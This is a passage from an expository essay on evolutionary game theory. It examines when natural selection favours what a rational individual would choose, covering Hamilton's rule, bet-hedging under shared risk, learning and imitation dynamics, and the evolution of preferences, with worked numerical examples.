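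Claim (b) is therefore true of some processes and false of others, and mathematicians find out which by proof or calculation. Akin starts with inheritance, payoffs and the presence of both types, and proves that the dominated type disappears. If a model assumed that its players were rational, it would have no cooperators to remove from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would rule out the feeble twin from the start. Where selection and rational choice agree, theorists derive the agreement from a model, so it cannot be one of the model's assumptions.

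## When does selection favour what a rational individual would reject?

The theorems that link the replicator dynamics to Nash equilibria rely on the assumptions that individuals meet at random, payoffs stay the same from year to year, and the population is so large that luck averages out. When one of these assumptions fails, selection can favour a trait that a rational individual would reject.

Whether selection favours what a rational individual would reject depends on what that individual wants. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober described a way of thinking common among biologists, which he called the heuristic of personification. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) explains it as the idea that selection favours a trait exactly when a rational individual who wanted to be as fit as possible would choose that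 trait from the options. The heuristic often works. To explain why vultures have broad wings, for example, a biologist can imagine being a vulture that wants many offspring and ask which wings would help. But Sober argued that the heuristic can mislead biologists about social traits such as cooperation.

### Partners who resemble each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to give its partner 3, defecting leaves an individual with 1 unit more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. A rational individual that cares only about its own number of offspring therefore defects. If partners meet at random, selection also favours defectors.

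Now suppose that each individual meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The table shows what happens when 20 per cent of the population cooperates.

| r | Cooperators' chance of a cooperating partner | Defectors' chance of a cooperating partner | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
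| ¼ | 40% | 15% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| ⅓ | 47% | 13% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ½ | 60% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

If the share of cooperators is x, a cooperator gets 3[r + (1 − r)x] − 1 on average and a defector gets 3(1 − r)x. The cooperator's advantage is 3r − 1, whatever x is. If r is more than a third, cooperators therefore spread until no defectors remain.

Akin's proof that selection removes strictly dominated strategies does not apply here. It requires the dominated type to have a lower average payoff in every state of the population, which dominance guarantees only if both types face the same mix of partners. In a Tanner lecture, Skyrms (2007) describes how the extreme case, in which like always meets like, changes which cells of the payoff table to compare. A rational player compares the payoffs within a column, 3 with 2 or 0 with −1. Selection in this case depends on the diagonal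 cells, where two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each.

Any single cooperator that defected by accident would still get 1 more than usual, whoever its partner was. But a lineage that always defected would tend to meet other defectors, and selection acts on the average success of the lineage.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1994 that decision theorists already had two ways of calculating an expected payoff. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) sets them out briefly. The first, which Skyrms names after the statistician Leonard Savage, weights the payoff from meeting each kind of partner by the overall probability of meeting that kind. The second, from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, uses the probability given one's own action. The two agree when partners meet at random, but otherwise only Jeffrey's formula gives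 the correct fitness.

As advice to a person, Jeffrey's method is controversial. Philosophers call it evidential decision theory, because it treats one's own action as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose a woman plays the game once against her twin brother, who makes the same choice as she does three times out of four. Jeffrey's method gives her ¾ × 3 − 1 = 1.25 for cooperating and ¼ × 3 = 0.75 for defecting, so she should cooperate. Critics reply that her choice has no effect on his, so she will get 1 more by defecting, whatever he has done.

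Sober knew of this dispute and concluded only that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample to the heuristic if rational agents never choose a dominated option. Anyone who thinks the woman should cooperate can keep the heuristic, because selection favours cooperation in the same cases where an evidential reasoner would cooperate.

Biologists can predict what evolves without settling the argument. A gene for cooperating does not cause its bearer's partner to cooperate, but the number of offspring the bearer has depends on which partners it meets. Skyrms writes that the real players in these models are the strategies, since individuals come and go.

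### Hamilton's rule

If the benefit is b and the cost is c, the same calculation shows that cooperators spread when

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. The quantity r, which biologists call relatedness, is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. In the table's row for r = ½, that is 60 − 10 = 50 per cent.

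Skyrms derives the rule from the two kinds of expectation. Under random meeting, a defector always does better than a cooperator by the cost of cooperating, here 0.6 against −0.4. When r is ½, cooperators meet cooperators 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, which raises their payoff by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Defectors meet cooperators 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, which lowers their payoff by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The correlation therefore improves cooperators' payoff relative to defectors' by 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1.

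Older work defined r as the chance that two individuals share a copy of a gene inherited from the same ancestor, which is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for a grandparent and grandchild. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3 can therefore spread if animals direct it at siblings (½ × 3 = 1.5, more than 1) but not if they direct it at grandchildren (¼ × 3 = 0.75, less than 1). Kinship is only one possible cause of the correlation, though. Hamilton wrote that it makes no difference whether altruists end up together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because a gene for altruism also affects where its carriers settle.

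### Good years and bad years

Selection can also favour a trait that a rational individual would reject when no other individual affects the trait's payoff. Suppose that a risky type of plant leaves 4 offspring in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a safe type always leaves 1.5. If good and bad years alternate, the risky type averages 2.25 offspring a year, 50% more than the safe type. A plant that wanted as many offspring as possible and did not know whether the year would be good or bad would choose to be risky. But selection favours the safe type, because over two years its numbers multiply by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), while those of the risky type multiply by 2 (4 × 0.5).

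After ten years, however, the risky type has multiplied by 4⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 32, and the safe type by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Growth multiplies from year to year, as it did for the species with separate generations, so each bad year halves the numbers the risky type has built up in good years. A simple average doesn't account for this. The right average is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same total growth. It is about 1.41 for the risky type and 1.5 for the safe one.

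The result depends on the bad years affecting every plant at once. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) uses economists' terms to distinguish two kinds of risk. A risk is aggregate if everyone shares the same luck, as with the weather, and idiosyncratic if each individual has its own, as often with predators. If each risky plant had its own even chance of 4 or 0.5 offspring, a large population would average very nearly 2.25 offspring per plant every year. Over ten years the risky type would multiply about 3,325 times, against 58 for the safe type.

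A single plant faces the same odds in both cases, an even chance of 4 or 0.5 offspring, so if it cared only about its own number of offspring, it would make the same choice in both. Selection favours the safe type when the plants all have the same luck and the risky type when they do not.

When the weather is random, the average can be misleading even over many years. If each year is good or bad with equal probability, the expected number of risky plants after ten years is again 3,325 for each one at the start. But nearly a third of that figure comes from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are good. The risky type outgrows the safe type in only 38 per cent of ten-year histories, and in fewer than 4 per cent of thousand-year histories.

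Okasha makes the point with a type that always leaves 5 offspring and one that leaves 9 or 1, depending on a coin toss shared by all its members. If the two types start in equal numbers, their expected numbers stay equal in every later generation. But the steady type makes up 36 per cent of the next generation if the variable type has a good year and 83 per cent if it has a bad one, an average of 60 per cent. Evolution depends on relative success, and the variable type loses more of its share in a bad year than it gains in a good one.

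### Inheriting a coin

There is a better design than the safe plant. Suppose a third type inherits a rule that makes each member risky with a probability of 45 per cent and safe otherwise. Its members average 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 2.625 offspring in a good year and 1.05 in a bad year.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Average | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always risky** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 32-fold |
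| **Always safe** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58-fold |
| **Risky with probability 45%** | 2.625 | 1.05 | 1.84 | 159-fold |

Biologists call this bet-hedging. William Cooper and Kaplan described such randomised development in 1982 and called it adaptive coin-flipping. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, compares it to investment. An investor who each year put 45 per cent of her money into an asset with the risky plant's returns, and the rest into one with the safe plant's, would also end up with 159 times her stake.

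The investor owns the whole portfolio, but each plant is only one of the bets. A plant whose coin flip makes it play safe can expect 1.5 offspring, when taking the risk would give it an expected 2.25. It would gain by ignoring the coin, but a lineage whose members all did so would grow more slowly in the long run.

Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, give a more extreme example of the conflict, in which an animal that chooses wrongly leaves no offspring. Animals nest in a valley or on a plateau. The weather is sunny 75 per cent of the time, and then a nest in the valley produces 3 offspring and one on the plateau produces none. When it rains, the valley floods and the results are reversed. The animals do not know what the weather will be, and each inherits a fixed probability of choosing the valley. The last column below gives the growth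 of each type over three sunny generations and a rainy one.

| Chance of nesting in the valley | Expected offspring of one animal | Growth over four generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.1-fold |
| 75% | 1.875 | 8.5-fold |
| 90% | 2.1 | 5.9-fold |
| 100% | 2.25 | Extinct |

An animal that wants as many offspring as possible should always choose the valley, but a type that always chooses the valley dies out the first time it rains. The type that grows fastest chooses the valley 75 per cent of the time, the same as the frequency of sunshine. Psychologists call this probability matching, and have seen it in people guessing the outcomes of a biased coin, who would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely side.

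In Brennan and Lo's simulation, ten animals that always chose the valley had nearly 16 million descendants after 13 generations and none after 14. The type that matched probabilities reached 174 million after 25 generations. The final sizes partly reflect luck, because the types did not share the same weather. In the seventh generation, for example, the type that always chose the valley tripled while the 90 per cent type shrank to less than a third. The growth rates in the table are not affected by this luck.

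Matching is exactly right only for some payoffs. For the plants, good years come half the time, but the best probability of being risky is 45 per cent. If the weather varied independently for each animal, selection would favour animals that always chose the valley, as it favoured the risky plants when each plant's luck was independent.

Randomising may look like a sacrifice for the good of the species, and Cooper and Kaplan interpreted it as a form of altruism. Zhang, Brennan and Lo argue in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (2014) that individuals who share a risk will look as if selection had acted on them as a group, even if each behaves mindlessly and on its own. In their opening example, the weather is sunny 80 per cent of the time, and the type that randomises in the same proportion takes over simply because the other types die out or grow more slowly.

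Coin-flipping also conflicts with the axioms behind expected utility. Someone who obeys them never ranks a gamble between two options above the better option, but selection favours the 45 per cent mixture over both pure types. According to Okasha, the economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that when individuals share a risk, evolution may therefore favour preferences that economists would call irrational.

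### Harming a rival

In a small population, an individual can increase its share of the next generation by reducing a rival's offspring, even if it leaves fewer itself. Suppose that three animals would each leave 4 offspring, but one is a mutant that gives up 1 of its own to attack a rival, which then leaves 3 fewer. The mutant leaves 3, its victim 1 and the third animal 4. The mutant's offspring make up 3 of the 8 young, or 37.5 per cent, compared with a third if it had not attacked.

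In a population of 100, the same attack would leave the mutant with 3 of 396 young, or 0.76 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Almost all the benefit of the victim's loss would go to the other 98 animals, which would lose no young.

Hamilton's rule covers this case if relatedness can be negative, and Okasha and Martens note that r can be as low as −1. If only one of three animals is an attacker, it never meets another attacker, while each of the others has an even chance of being paired with it. Relatedness is the difference between these two probabilities, so r = 0 − ½ = −½. The "benefit" to the victim is −3, so rb = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. With one attacker in a population of 100, r is −1/99 and rb is only 0.03, which is below the cost.

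An individual that wanted as many offspring as possible would not attack in either population. But its choice would change if it counted only offspring that survive to adulthood. Suppose the habitat has room for three adults and all the young have an equal chance of a place. The attacker can then expect 3 × 3/8 = 1.125 surviving offspring, compared with 1 if it leaves its rival alone. Its lineage may still die out, because chance has a large effect among only three animals.

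### Changing what the rational individual wants

Defenders of the heuristic can respond to the other cases in the same way, by changing the quantity that the imaginary individual tries to maximise. Alan Grafen has done most to develop this idea, which he calls the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy. The quantity has to be a property of the individual. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he objects that the geometric mean principle is about a population, so it does not specify what a single organism is trying to do.

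For cooperation, the usual candidate is inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens define it for a two-player game as one's own payoff plus r times the partner's. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = ½, the payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 | −1 + ½ × 3 = 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 3 + ½ × (−1) = 2.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns, so rational players with these preferences cooperate. In general, cooperating is better by rb − c, and cooperators spread when this quantity is positive. The heuristic works again, and it no longer matters whether the players reason by Jeffrey's method or by dominance.

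For the plants, the solution is to count offspring relative to the population's average that year. Okasha credits the mathematical biologist John McNamara with an equivalent version, in which the individual maximises expected offspring but gives less weight to years in which the whole population does well. If every plant has the 45 per cent coin, the average is 2.625 offspring in good years and 1.05 in bad ones. Dividing the equal chances of each kind of year by these averages, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives good years a weight of 2/7 and bad years 5/7. The risky option is then worth 4 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 5/7 = 1.5, the same as the safe one. A plant that maximises this weighted average therefore gains nothing by ignoring its coin, just as no animal gains by switching strategy at the mixed equilibrium of the Hawk-Dove game.

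This version works only if coin-flipping types exist. If every plant must be either risky or safe for life, the safe type takes over. But a plant in that population would give good and bad years equal weight, so it would value the risky option at 2.25 and the safe one at 1.5. It would choose the risky option, even though a risky lineage would shrink relative to the others in the long run.

### Is there always something that selection maximises?

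Inclusive fitness, as defined above, works as a goal only if payoffs are additive. Suppose that two cooperators interfere with each other, so that each gets 1.2 instead of 2, while the other payoffs stay the same and r is still ½. Selection then leads to a stable mixture with 25 per cent cooperators. In that mixture, 62.5 per cent of cooperators' partners cooperate, so cooperators average 0.625 × 1.2 − 0.375 × 1 = 0.375. Only 12.5 per cent of defectors' partners cooperate, so defectors average 0.125 × 3 = 0.375.

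Okasha and Martens compare several goals in games of this kind. One, from a 1979 paper by Grafen, is an average that gives weight r to what a player would get if the partner made the same choice and weight 1 − r to what the player gets given the partner's actual choice.

| | Own payoff | Own payoff plus half the partner's | Grafen's 1979 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
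| **Defect against a cooperator** | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Cooperate with a defector** | −1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cooperation at the Nash equilibrium** | 0% | 42% | 25% |

Only Grafen's 1979 payoff gives the result that selection reaches. A player who believed that the partner would copy them with probability r would expect this payoff, so maximising it resembles Jeffrey's way of reasoning. Other goals would give the same result, because adding the same amount to both of a player's payoffs against a given choice by the partner does not change which reply is best. The match therefore does not identify one thing that the organisms are "really" trying to maximise.

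Skyrms gives a starker example with clones, which always meet their own type. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, so selection favours cooperators. But a defector who met a cooperator would get 7 and leave the cooperator with 1. If each player tried to maximise its own payoff plus its partner's, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 and defecting against a cooperator would be worth 8, so rational players would not all cooperate. Skyrms attributes this wrong prediction to multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs instead of by payoff differences. He shows that inclusive fitness, calculated as Hamilton defined it in 1964, always equals ordinary expected fitness.

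A rule that always predicts selection correctly may still not provide a goal that organisms behave as if they pursue. Some biologists keep Hamilton's rule exact when payoffs are not additive by replacing b and c with average effects measured in the current population. In the example with 1.2 for mutual cooperation, the measured benefit falls from 2.73 when cooperators are very rare to 2.47 when they are very common, and the measured cost rises from 1.27 to 1.53. Half the benefit exceeds the cost when cooperators are very rare and falls below it when they are very common, so the rule correctly predicts a mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators. But Okasha and Martens argue that an agent's goal has to stay fixed. If the goal may change whenever the population changes, the claim that organisms behave as if they pursue it is trivial.

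Grafen gave the analogy a general foundation in 2006, with a proof that connects changes in gene frequencies to individuals who maximise inclusive fitness. The proof assumes that costs and benefits add up. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha examined this work together with two older results, Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes and Fisher's fundamental theorem, all of which depend on restrictive assumptions. Okasha concluded that theory does not justify the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists who rely on it need evidence from the organisms they study. In the Hawk-Dove population, for example, average fitness fell as Hawks spread.

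Paternotte (2020) applies Okasha and Martens's method and finds it unlikely that individuals in general maximise any one function. He prefers to look for a quantity that the whole population maximises. Okasha and Martens leave it open whether Grafen's 1979 payoff works in models with several partners, different classes of individual or more realistic genetics. They also assume that r stays constant as the population evolves, which is not true in every model.

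Sober's critics have shown that his counterexample depends on what the rational individual wants and how it reasons. When payoffs are additive and relatedness is constant, a biologist can safely imagine an individual that maximises inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens have shown that this does not work for all social behaviour. To find the right goal in a new case, a theorist must first work out what selection does. A field biologist who expected 42 per cent cooperation in the example above, and found 25 per cent, might decide that the animals were badly adapted when the population had reached its stable state.

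## If animals learn and choose, does rationality come back into the models?

Viruses and trees cannot deliberate, so models that work for them do not need deliberation. But many animals choose between options. Deer look each other over before they fight, birds try several feeding places and return to the best, and people copy neighbours who prosper. A biologist who models such a species has to specify what individuals inherit, which might be a single act, a rule for choosing acts, a way of learning, or the preferences behind a choice. Whether the model assumes any rationality depends on which of these they inherit.

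### Rules that depend on the situation

A strategy specifies what an animal does in every situation it may meet. "Always fight" is a very simple strategy. "If larger, fight; if smaller, retreat" is a conditional strategy, because what the animal does depends on the circumstances.

In this example of the Hawk-Dove game, V = 2 and C = 4. The larger animal always wins a fight, both animals can see which is larger, and each animal is larger in half of its contests. The table gives the payoffs in a population where nearly every animal plays Hawk when larger and Dove when smaller.

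| Rule | When larger | When smaller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk if larger, Dove if smaller** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Always Dove** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Always Hawk** | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| **Dove if larger, Hawk if smaller** | 1 | −4 | −1½ |

The common rule does best, so it is an ESS. When contestants differed only in who arrived first, the opposite convention was just as stable. Here it is not stable, because if small animals attacked and large ones gave way, a mutant that always attacked would win every contest.

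Animals with the common rule fight on some days and retreat on others, but they never change their strategy. Their offspring inherit the whole rule, and whether selection favours it depends on its average success relative to other rules, as with the cinquefoils that grew differently among tall and short neighbours. As in the basic game, the payoffs are the same whether an animal acts by reflex or by thought.

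A rule can also depend on the past. Suppose that two animals play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times, with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first meeting and then does whatever the partner did last. Two animals that follow this rule always cooperate and get 20 each. A constant defector that meets one gets 3 in the first meeting and nothing afterwards, and leaves its partner with −1. Tit for tat therefore does better than constant defection when the partner plays tit for tat (20 versus 3), but worse when the partner always defects (−1 versus 0). So neither rule dominates the other over ten meetings, although defecting strictly dominates cooperating in a single meeting.

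In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik uses such cases to distinguish a game's immediate consequences from a strategy's effects on lifetime fitness. Biologists often put the immediate consequences in a payoff table and treat them as effects on fitness. To follow tit for tat, an animal has to recognise its partner and remember the partner's last move, but it does not have to predict the next one.

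### Learning a stable strategy

Learning can take animals to an ESS without genetic change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, quotes an early suggestion of this from Hamilton's paper on sex ratios. Hamilton had found that when two females share a host, the best proportion of sons is a quarter, and he added that "two naïve players" would quickly learn to play that proportion by trial and error.

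In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley argued that selection would favour a learning rule that brings animals to the ESS of whatever game they are playing. He proposed that an animal uses each behaviour with a probability equal to that behaviour's share of the animal's total payoff so far. Older payoffs count for less, and a small starting value for each behaviour keeps the animal trying all of them.

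Suppose ten birds feed at two places, which supply 60 and 40 seeds a minute, and the birds at each place share the seeds equally. With five birds at each place, each bird at the first gets 12 seeds a minute and each bird at the second gets 8. Every bird therefore builds up a larger total from the first place and goes there more often. The numbers settle at about six birds at the first place and four at the second, when each bird gets 10 seeds a minute and none would gain by moving.

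Harley's rule closely resembles selection. If the bird forgets nothing, one more visit changes its probability p of going to the first place by about p(a − m)/S on average, where a is its payoff there, m is its average payoff over both places, and S is its total payoff so far. This is the replicator equation with a probability in place of a population share, except that learning slows as S grows. The bird needs to remember its rewards, but it doesn't need to know that other birds affect them.

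Biologists who study animals with flexible behaviour usually leave out the learning and predict the ESS directly. This practice assumes that psychological mechanisms such as learning do not prevent an animal from behaving in the best way. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption the behavioural gambit in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, by analogy with the older phenotypic gambit, which assumes that genetics does not prevent the best trait from evolving.

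The gambit can fail because an animal uses only a few learning rules across many situations. Suppose food lies in one of two places and moves to the other between visits one time in ten. A bird that stays after finding food and switches after finding none always goes where the food was last time, so it succeeds on 90 per cent of its visits. Selection would favour this rule over always staying in one place, which succeeds half the time.

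Suppose the bird can feed at two places that yield food at random, one on 60 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent. It leaves the better place after 40 per cent of its visits there and the worse place after 80 per cent, so it makes two thirds of its visits to the better place and finds food 47 per cent of the time. A biologist who relied on the behavioural gambit would predict that the bird always went to the better place, where it would find food 60 per cent of the time.

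The bird's rule may still be the best one for the conditions its ancestors met, so its failure is not evidence against selection. But the failure shows how an assumption that resembles rationality can enter a model of animal behaviour. The behavioural gambit assumes that animals perform the best act in every situation, however they arrive at it. Biologists can drop this assumption by modelling competition between learning rules instead of between acts, but they then have to find out which rules animals use. Afshar, Hall and Giraldeau reported in 2015 that when food patches vary in quality, zebra finches take more of the food that other finches have found. They interpreted this as support for a rule in which a bird keeps a running value for each behaviour and moves it part of the way towards the latest payoff.

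### Copying those who do better

People also learn from each other, and pairwise imitation produces the replicator dynamics exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the proof to the economist Karl Schlag in 1998. Suppose farmers use several methods, and a share xᵢ of them use method i, which has payoff Fᵢ. Now and then each farmer meets another at random. If the other did better, the farmer adopts the other's method with probability s times the difference in payoff.

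In a share xᵢxⱼ of these comparisons, a farmer with method j looks at one with method i, and in an equal share the roles are reversed. Only the farmer with the lower payoff ever switches, so method i gains s·xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) from method j, which is a loss if the difference is negative. Adding up over all the other methods gives

dxᵢ/dt = s·xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ) = s·xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

For example, suppose method A yields 6, method B yields 4, s is 0.1, and 20 per cent of farmers use A. A fifth of the B farmers meet an A farmer, and a fifth of those switch, so 3.2 per cent of all farmers move from B to A. The formula gives the same result, 0.1 × 0.2 × (6 − 4.4).

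The probability of switching has to be proportional to the difference in harvests, because harvests depend partly on luck. Suppose a risky method yields 10 with a probability of 45 per cent and nothing otherwise, while a safe one always yields 4. The risky method is better on average, at 4.5. If farmers copied anyone who had done better, whatever the difference, the safe method would spread, because it does better in 55 per cent of comparisons. With proportional copying, the pull towards the risky method is 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 and the pull away from it is 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. The net pull is 0.5, which equals the difference between the averages. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof that the result holds when individuals compare their latest payoffs and copy only those who did better.

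The equation is the same as for inherited strategies, but imitation asks four things of individuals that selection does not:

- They must notice what strategy someone else is using and be able to adopt it.
- They must find out how well that person did.
- They must compare that person's success with their own.
- They must want to do better, and switch more readily when the difference is larger.

Traulsen and Hauert accept that imitators make decisions, but consider these very different from the decisions of classical players, because copying takes only minimal cognitive abilities. Modellers also have to specify details that selection does not require. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* lists how individuals search for information, when they stop searching and how they combine what they find into a decision.

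Imitators also rely on other people's past success as a guide to how they themselves will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this can mislead them when a strategy did well only because of the current mix of strategies. Other learning rules require more information. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule, one of the rules that can keep a strictly dominated strategy in use, people must know the payoffs even of strategies that nobody is using.

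### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

Farmers can compare harvests because they measure them in the same unit. Different people's utilities, the payoffs of classical game theory, have no common unit. If Ann's strategy gives her a utility of 6 and Ben's gives him 4, Ben cannot use these numbers to decide whether to copy her.

In *Evolutionary game theory, interpersonal comparisons and natural selection*, also from 2011, Grüne-Yanoff argued that this presents social scientists with a dilemma. Among people, strategies often spread without their users having more children, so the biological reading of the theory applies only in limited cases. If strategies spread in another way, such as imitation, the model implies that one person's payoff can be compared with another's. Social scientists can avoid the comparison by reinterpreting both how strategies replicate and what selects them,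 but then they can no longer call the process natural selection.

Harley's learning rule requires no comparison between individuals, because each animal weighs only its own rewards. But all the change takes place within one animal, rather than through some strategies out-reproducing others.

The usual solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to let payoffs stand for something that people always want more of and can compare, such as money or land, though this severely limits the problems that the models can address. Some philosophers have hoped that biology could provide a more general solution, reasoning that members of one species should have similarly structured utilities. Armin Schulz replies that cultural learning was crucial to the evolution of human minds, so shared ancestry alone does not make people's utilities comparable. He still thinks that evolutionary theory can contribute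 to the question. Models of inherited strategies avoid the difficulty, because an offspring counts the same whoever its parent is.

### Selection on preferences

Unlike the players of classical game theory, imitators do not work out what to do from what they want. Economists have put this ability into evolutionary models by letting individuals inherit preferences and choose rationally according to them. The results of these choices determine how many offspring the individuals have. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that a player's utility function then defines its strategy. Selection acts on numbers of offspring, but according to Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, whether it favours individuals who want as many offspring as possible depends on whether individuals can see each other's preferences.

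In her example, two people fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort of x and the other an effort of y, the first has a fitness of (10 − y/2)x − x². The other's effort lowers the return because it leaves fewer fish. Someone who wants to maximise fitness does best with an effort of 5 − y/4, so two such people each settle at an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16.

Now suppose that a few people are spiteful, and want to maximise their own fitness minus half of the other person's. Their best effort is 5 − y/8, so they cut back less when the other person fishes hard. When a spiteful person meets a fitness-maximiser and each knows what the other wants, the spiteful one makes an effort of 4.52 and the fitness-maximiser 3.87. Their fitness is:

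| | Against a fitness-maximiser | Against a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-maximiser** | 16.00 | 14.98 |
| **Spiteful person** | 16.02 | 14.81 |

Spiteful people can therefore invade, although they do not want to maximise their fitness. They gain because the fitness-maximiser knows that they will fish hard and responds by fishing less. Spite this strong cannot take over, because spiteful people do badly against each other. Among preferences that add or subtract some fraction of the other person's fitness, the only stable one here subtracts a fifth of it. Everyone then makes an effort of 4.17 and has a fitness of 15.6, less than the fitness-maximisers had.

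In a joint hunt, where each person's effort raises the other's return (+ y/2 in place of − y/2), selection favours altruism. The stable preference is to maximise one's own fitness plus a third of the partner's. In a population with this preference, each person has a fitness of 46.9, compared with 44.4 in a population of fitness-maximisers.

The result changes if people cannot see each other's preferences. The fitness-maximisers then keep making an effort of 4, because nearly everyone they meet is like them. A rare spiteful person makes an effort of 4.5 and has a fitness of only 15.75, so spite cannot spread. Alger reports proofs that fitness-maximising preferences are stable in a wide range of games when preferences are hidden, the population is large and partners meet at random.

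When partners tend to share their preferences, as relatives do, the stable preference under hidden information changes again. It has the same formula as Grafen's 1979 payoff, which gives weight r to what would happen if the partner made the same choice. Okasha and Martens asked whether organisms behave as if they maximise this quantity, whereas the people in Alger's model want to maximise it. Alger compares this preference to Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

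These models assume rationality. Alger's calculations rely on it whenever they derive an equilibrium from the players' preferences. But a model without it sometimes gives the same results. Biologists have modelled animals that inherit a rule for responding to a partner's last move, such as making an effort of 5 − y/8 if the partner's last effort was y. Two animals that adjust to each other by such rules settle at the same efforts as rational people with the corresponding preferences.

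Alger argues that a fundamental difference remains, because preferences guide individuals in completely new situations. If so, telling the two apart requires putting individuals in a new situation. Correctly predicting the fishers' behaviour in the lake would not show that they reasoned.

### Rational players who misjudge the game

Salahshour (2025), in *Perceptual rationality*, keeps individuals rational but lets selection act on how they perceive the payoffs. Each member of a group can pay 1 into a common fund, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among the whole group. In a group of five with r = 3, a contributor gets back only 0.6 from its own contribution, so a player who sees the payoffs correctly does not contribute. But each individual inherits its own estimates of the cost and the benefit, and contributes whenever the estimated benefit is larger. An individual that estimates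 the cost at 0.4 and the benefit at 0.6 is rational to contribute, given that mistake.

In this simple version, the reasoning makes little difference, because everyone whose estimated benefit exceeds the estimated cost acts like an individual with the inherited rule "contribute" and has the same payoffs. The second version lets individuals also inherit a tendency to adjust their estimates towards the group's average, so the same person may contribute in one group and not in another. Selection can then maintain several types of individual or make them rise and fall in cycles. Salahshour concludes that rational decisions can produce lasting differences in behaviour, which theorists had usually attributed to limits on rationality.

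He proposes replacing the phenotypic gambit with a "mechanistic gambit", in which biologists study how decision-making mechanisms evolve instead of how behaviour evolves. This may suit people and some animals. For an organism without a mechanism that estimates costs and benefits, it would add an assumption that the older models did not need.

### Weaker rationality, or none

In a discussion of human behaviour, the Stanford Encyclopedia says that evolutionary game theory is better equipped than the classical theory to handle "weaker rationality assumptions", a phrase that suggests some rationality always remains. Economists turned to the evolutionary theory because, by the late 1980s, they were uncomfortable with how much classical players had to know and work out. Grüne-Yanoff quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who remarked that "insects can hardly be said to think at all" and yet game theory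 sometimes predicts what they do.

According to Potochnik, biologists usually use a game to represent selection on lasting traits in a population, but they can also use one to represent change within an individual's lifetime. In the second case, a strategy is something the individual does, a payoff is the immediate result, and the individual changes through learning or development.

Her example, from the biologist Joan Roughgarden, is a pair of nesting birds. If one guards the nest while the other forages, the guard gets 4 and the forager, which risks meeting a predator, gets 2. If both guard, each gets 1, and if both forage, each gets 0. If guarding and foraging were inherited traits, selection would lead to one sex always guarding and the other always foraging. Birds that could respond to each other might take turns and average 3 each, and neither would gain by refusing its turn on a given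 day. The inherited trait would then be a way of signalling or negotiating, which a model with only the two simple traits leaves out.

Roughgarden concluded that the standard models require genetic determinism. Potochnik disagrees, arguing that biologists can leave learning out of a model to isolate the effect of selection without denying that learning happens. She warns them not to conclude from a successful model that the animals do not learn.

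The models therefore differ in what they ask of individuals.

| What the model follows | What each individual must do | What the payoffs measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited acts or rules** | Carry out the act or rule | Offspring |
| **Learning by trial and error** | Try things and keep track of the rewards | Whatever rewards that individual |
| **Imitation** | Observe others' success and compare it with its own | Something comparable between individuals |
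| **Inherited preferences** | Work out a best choice from its preferences and what it expects others to do | Preferences for the choice, offspring for selection |

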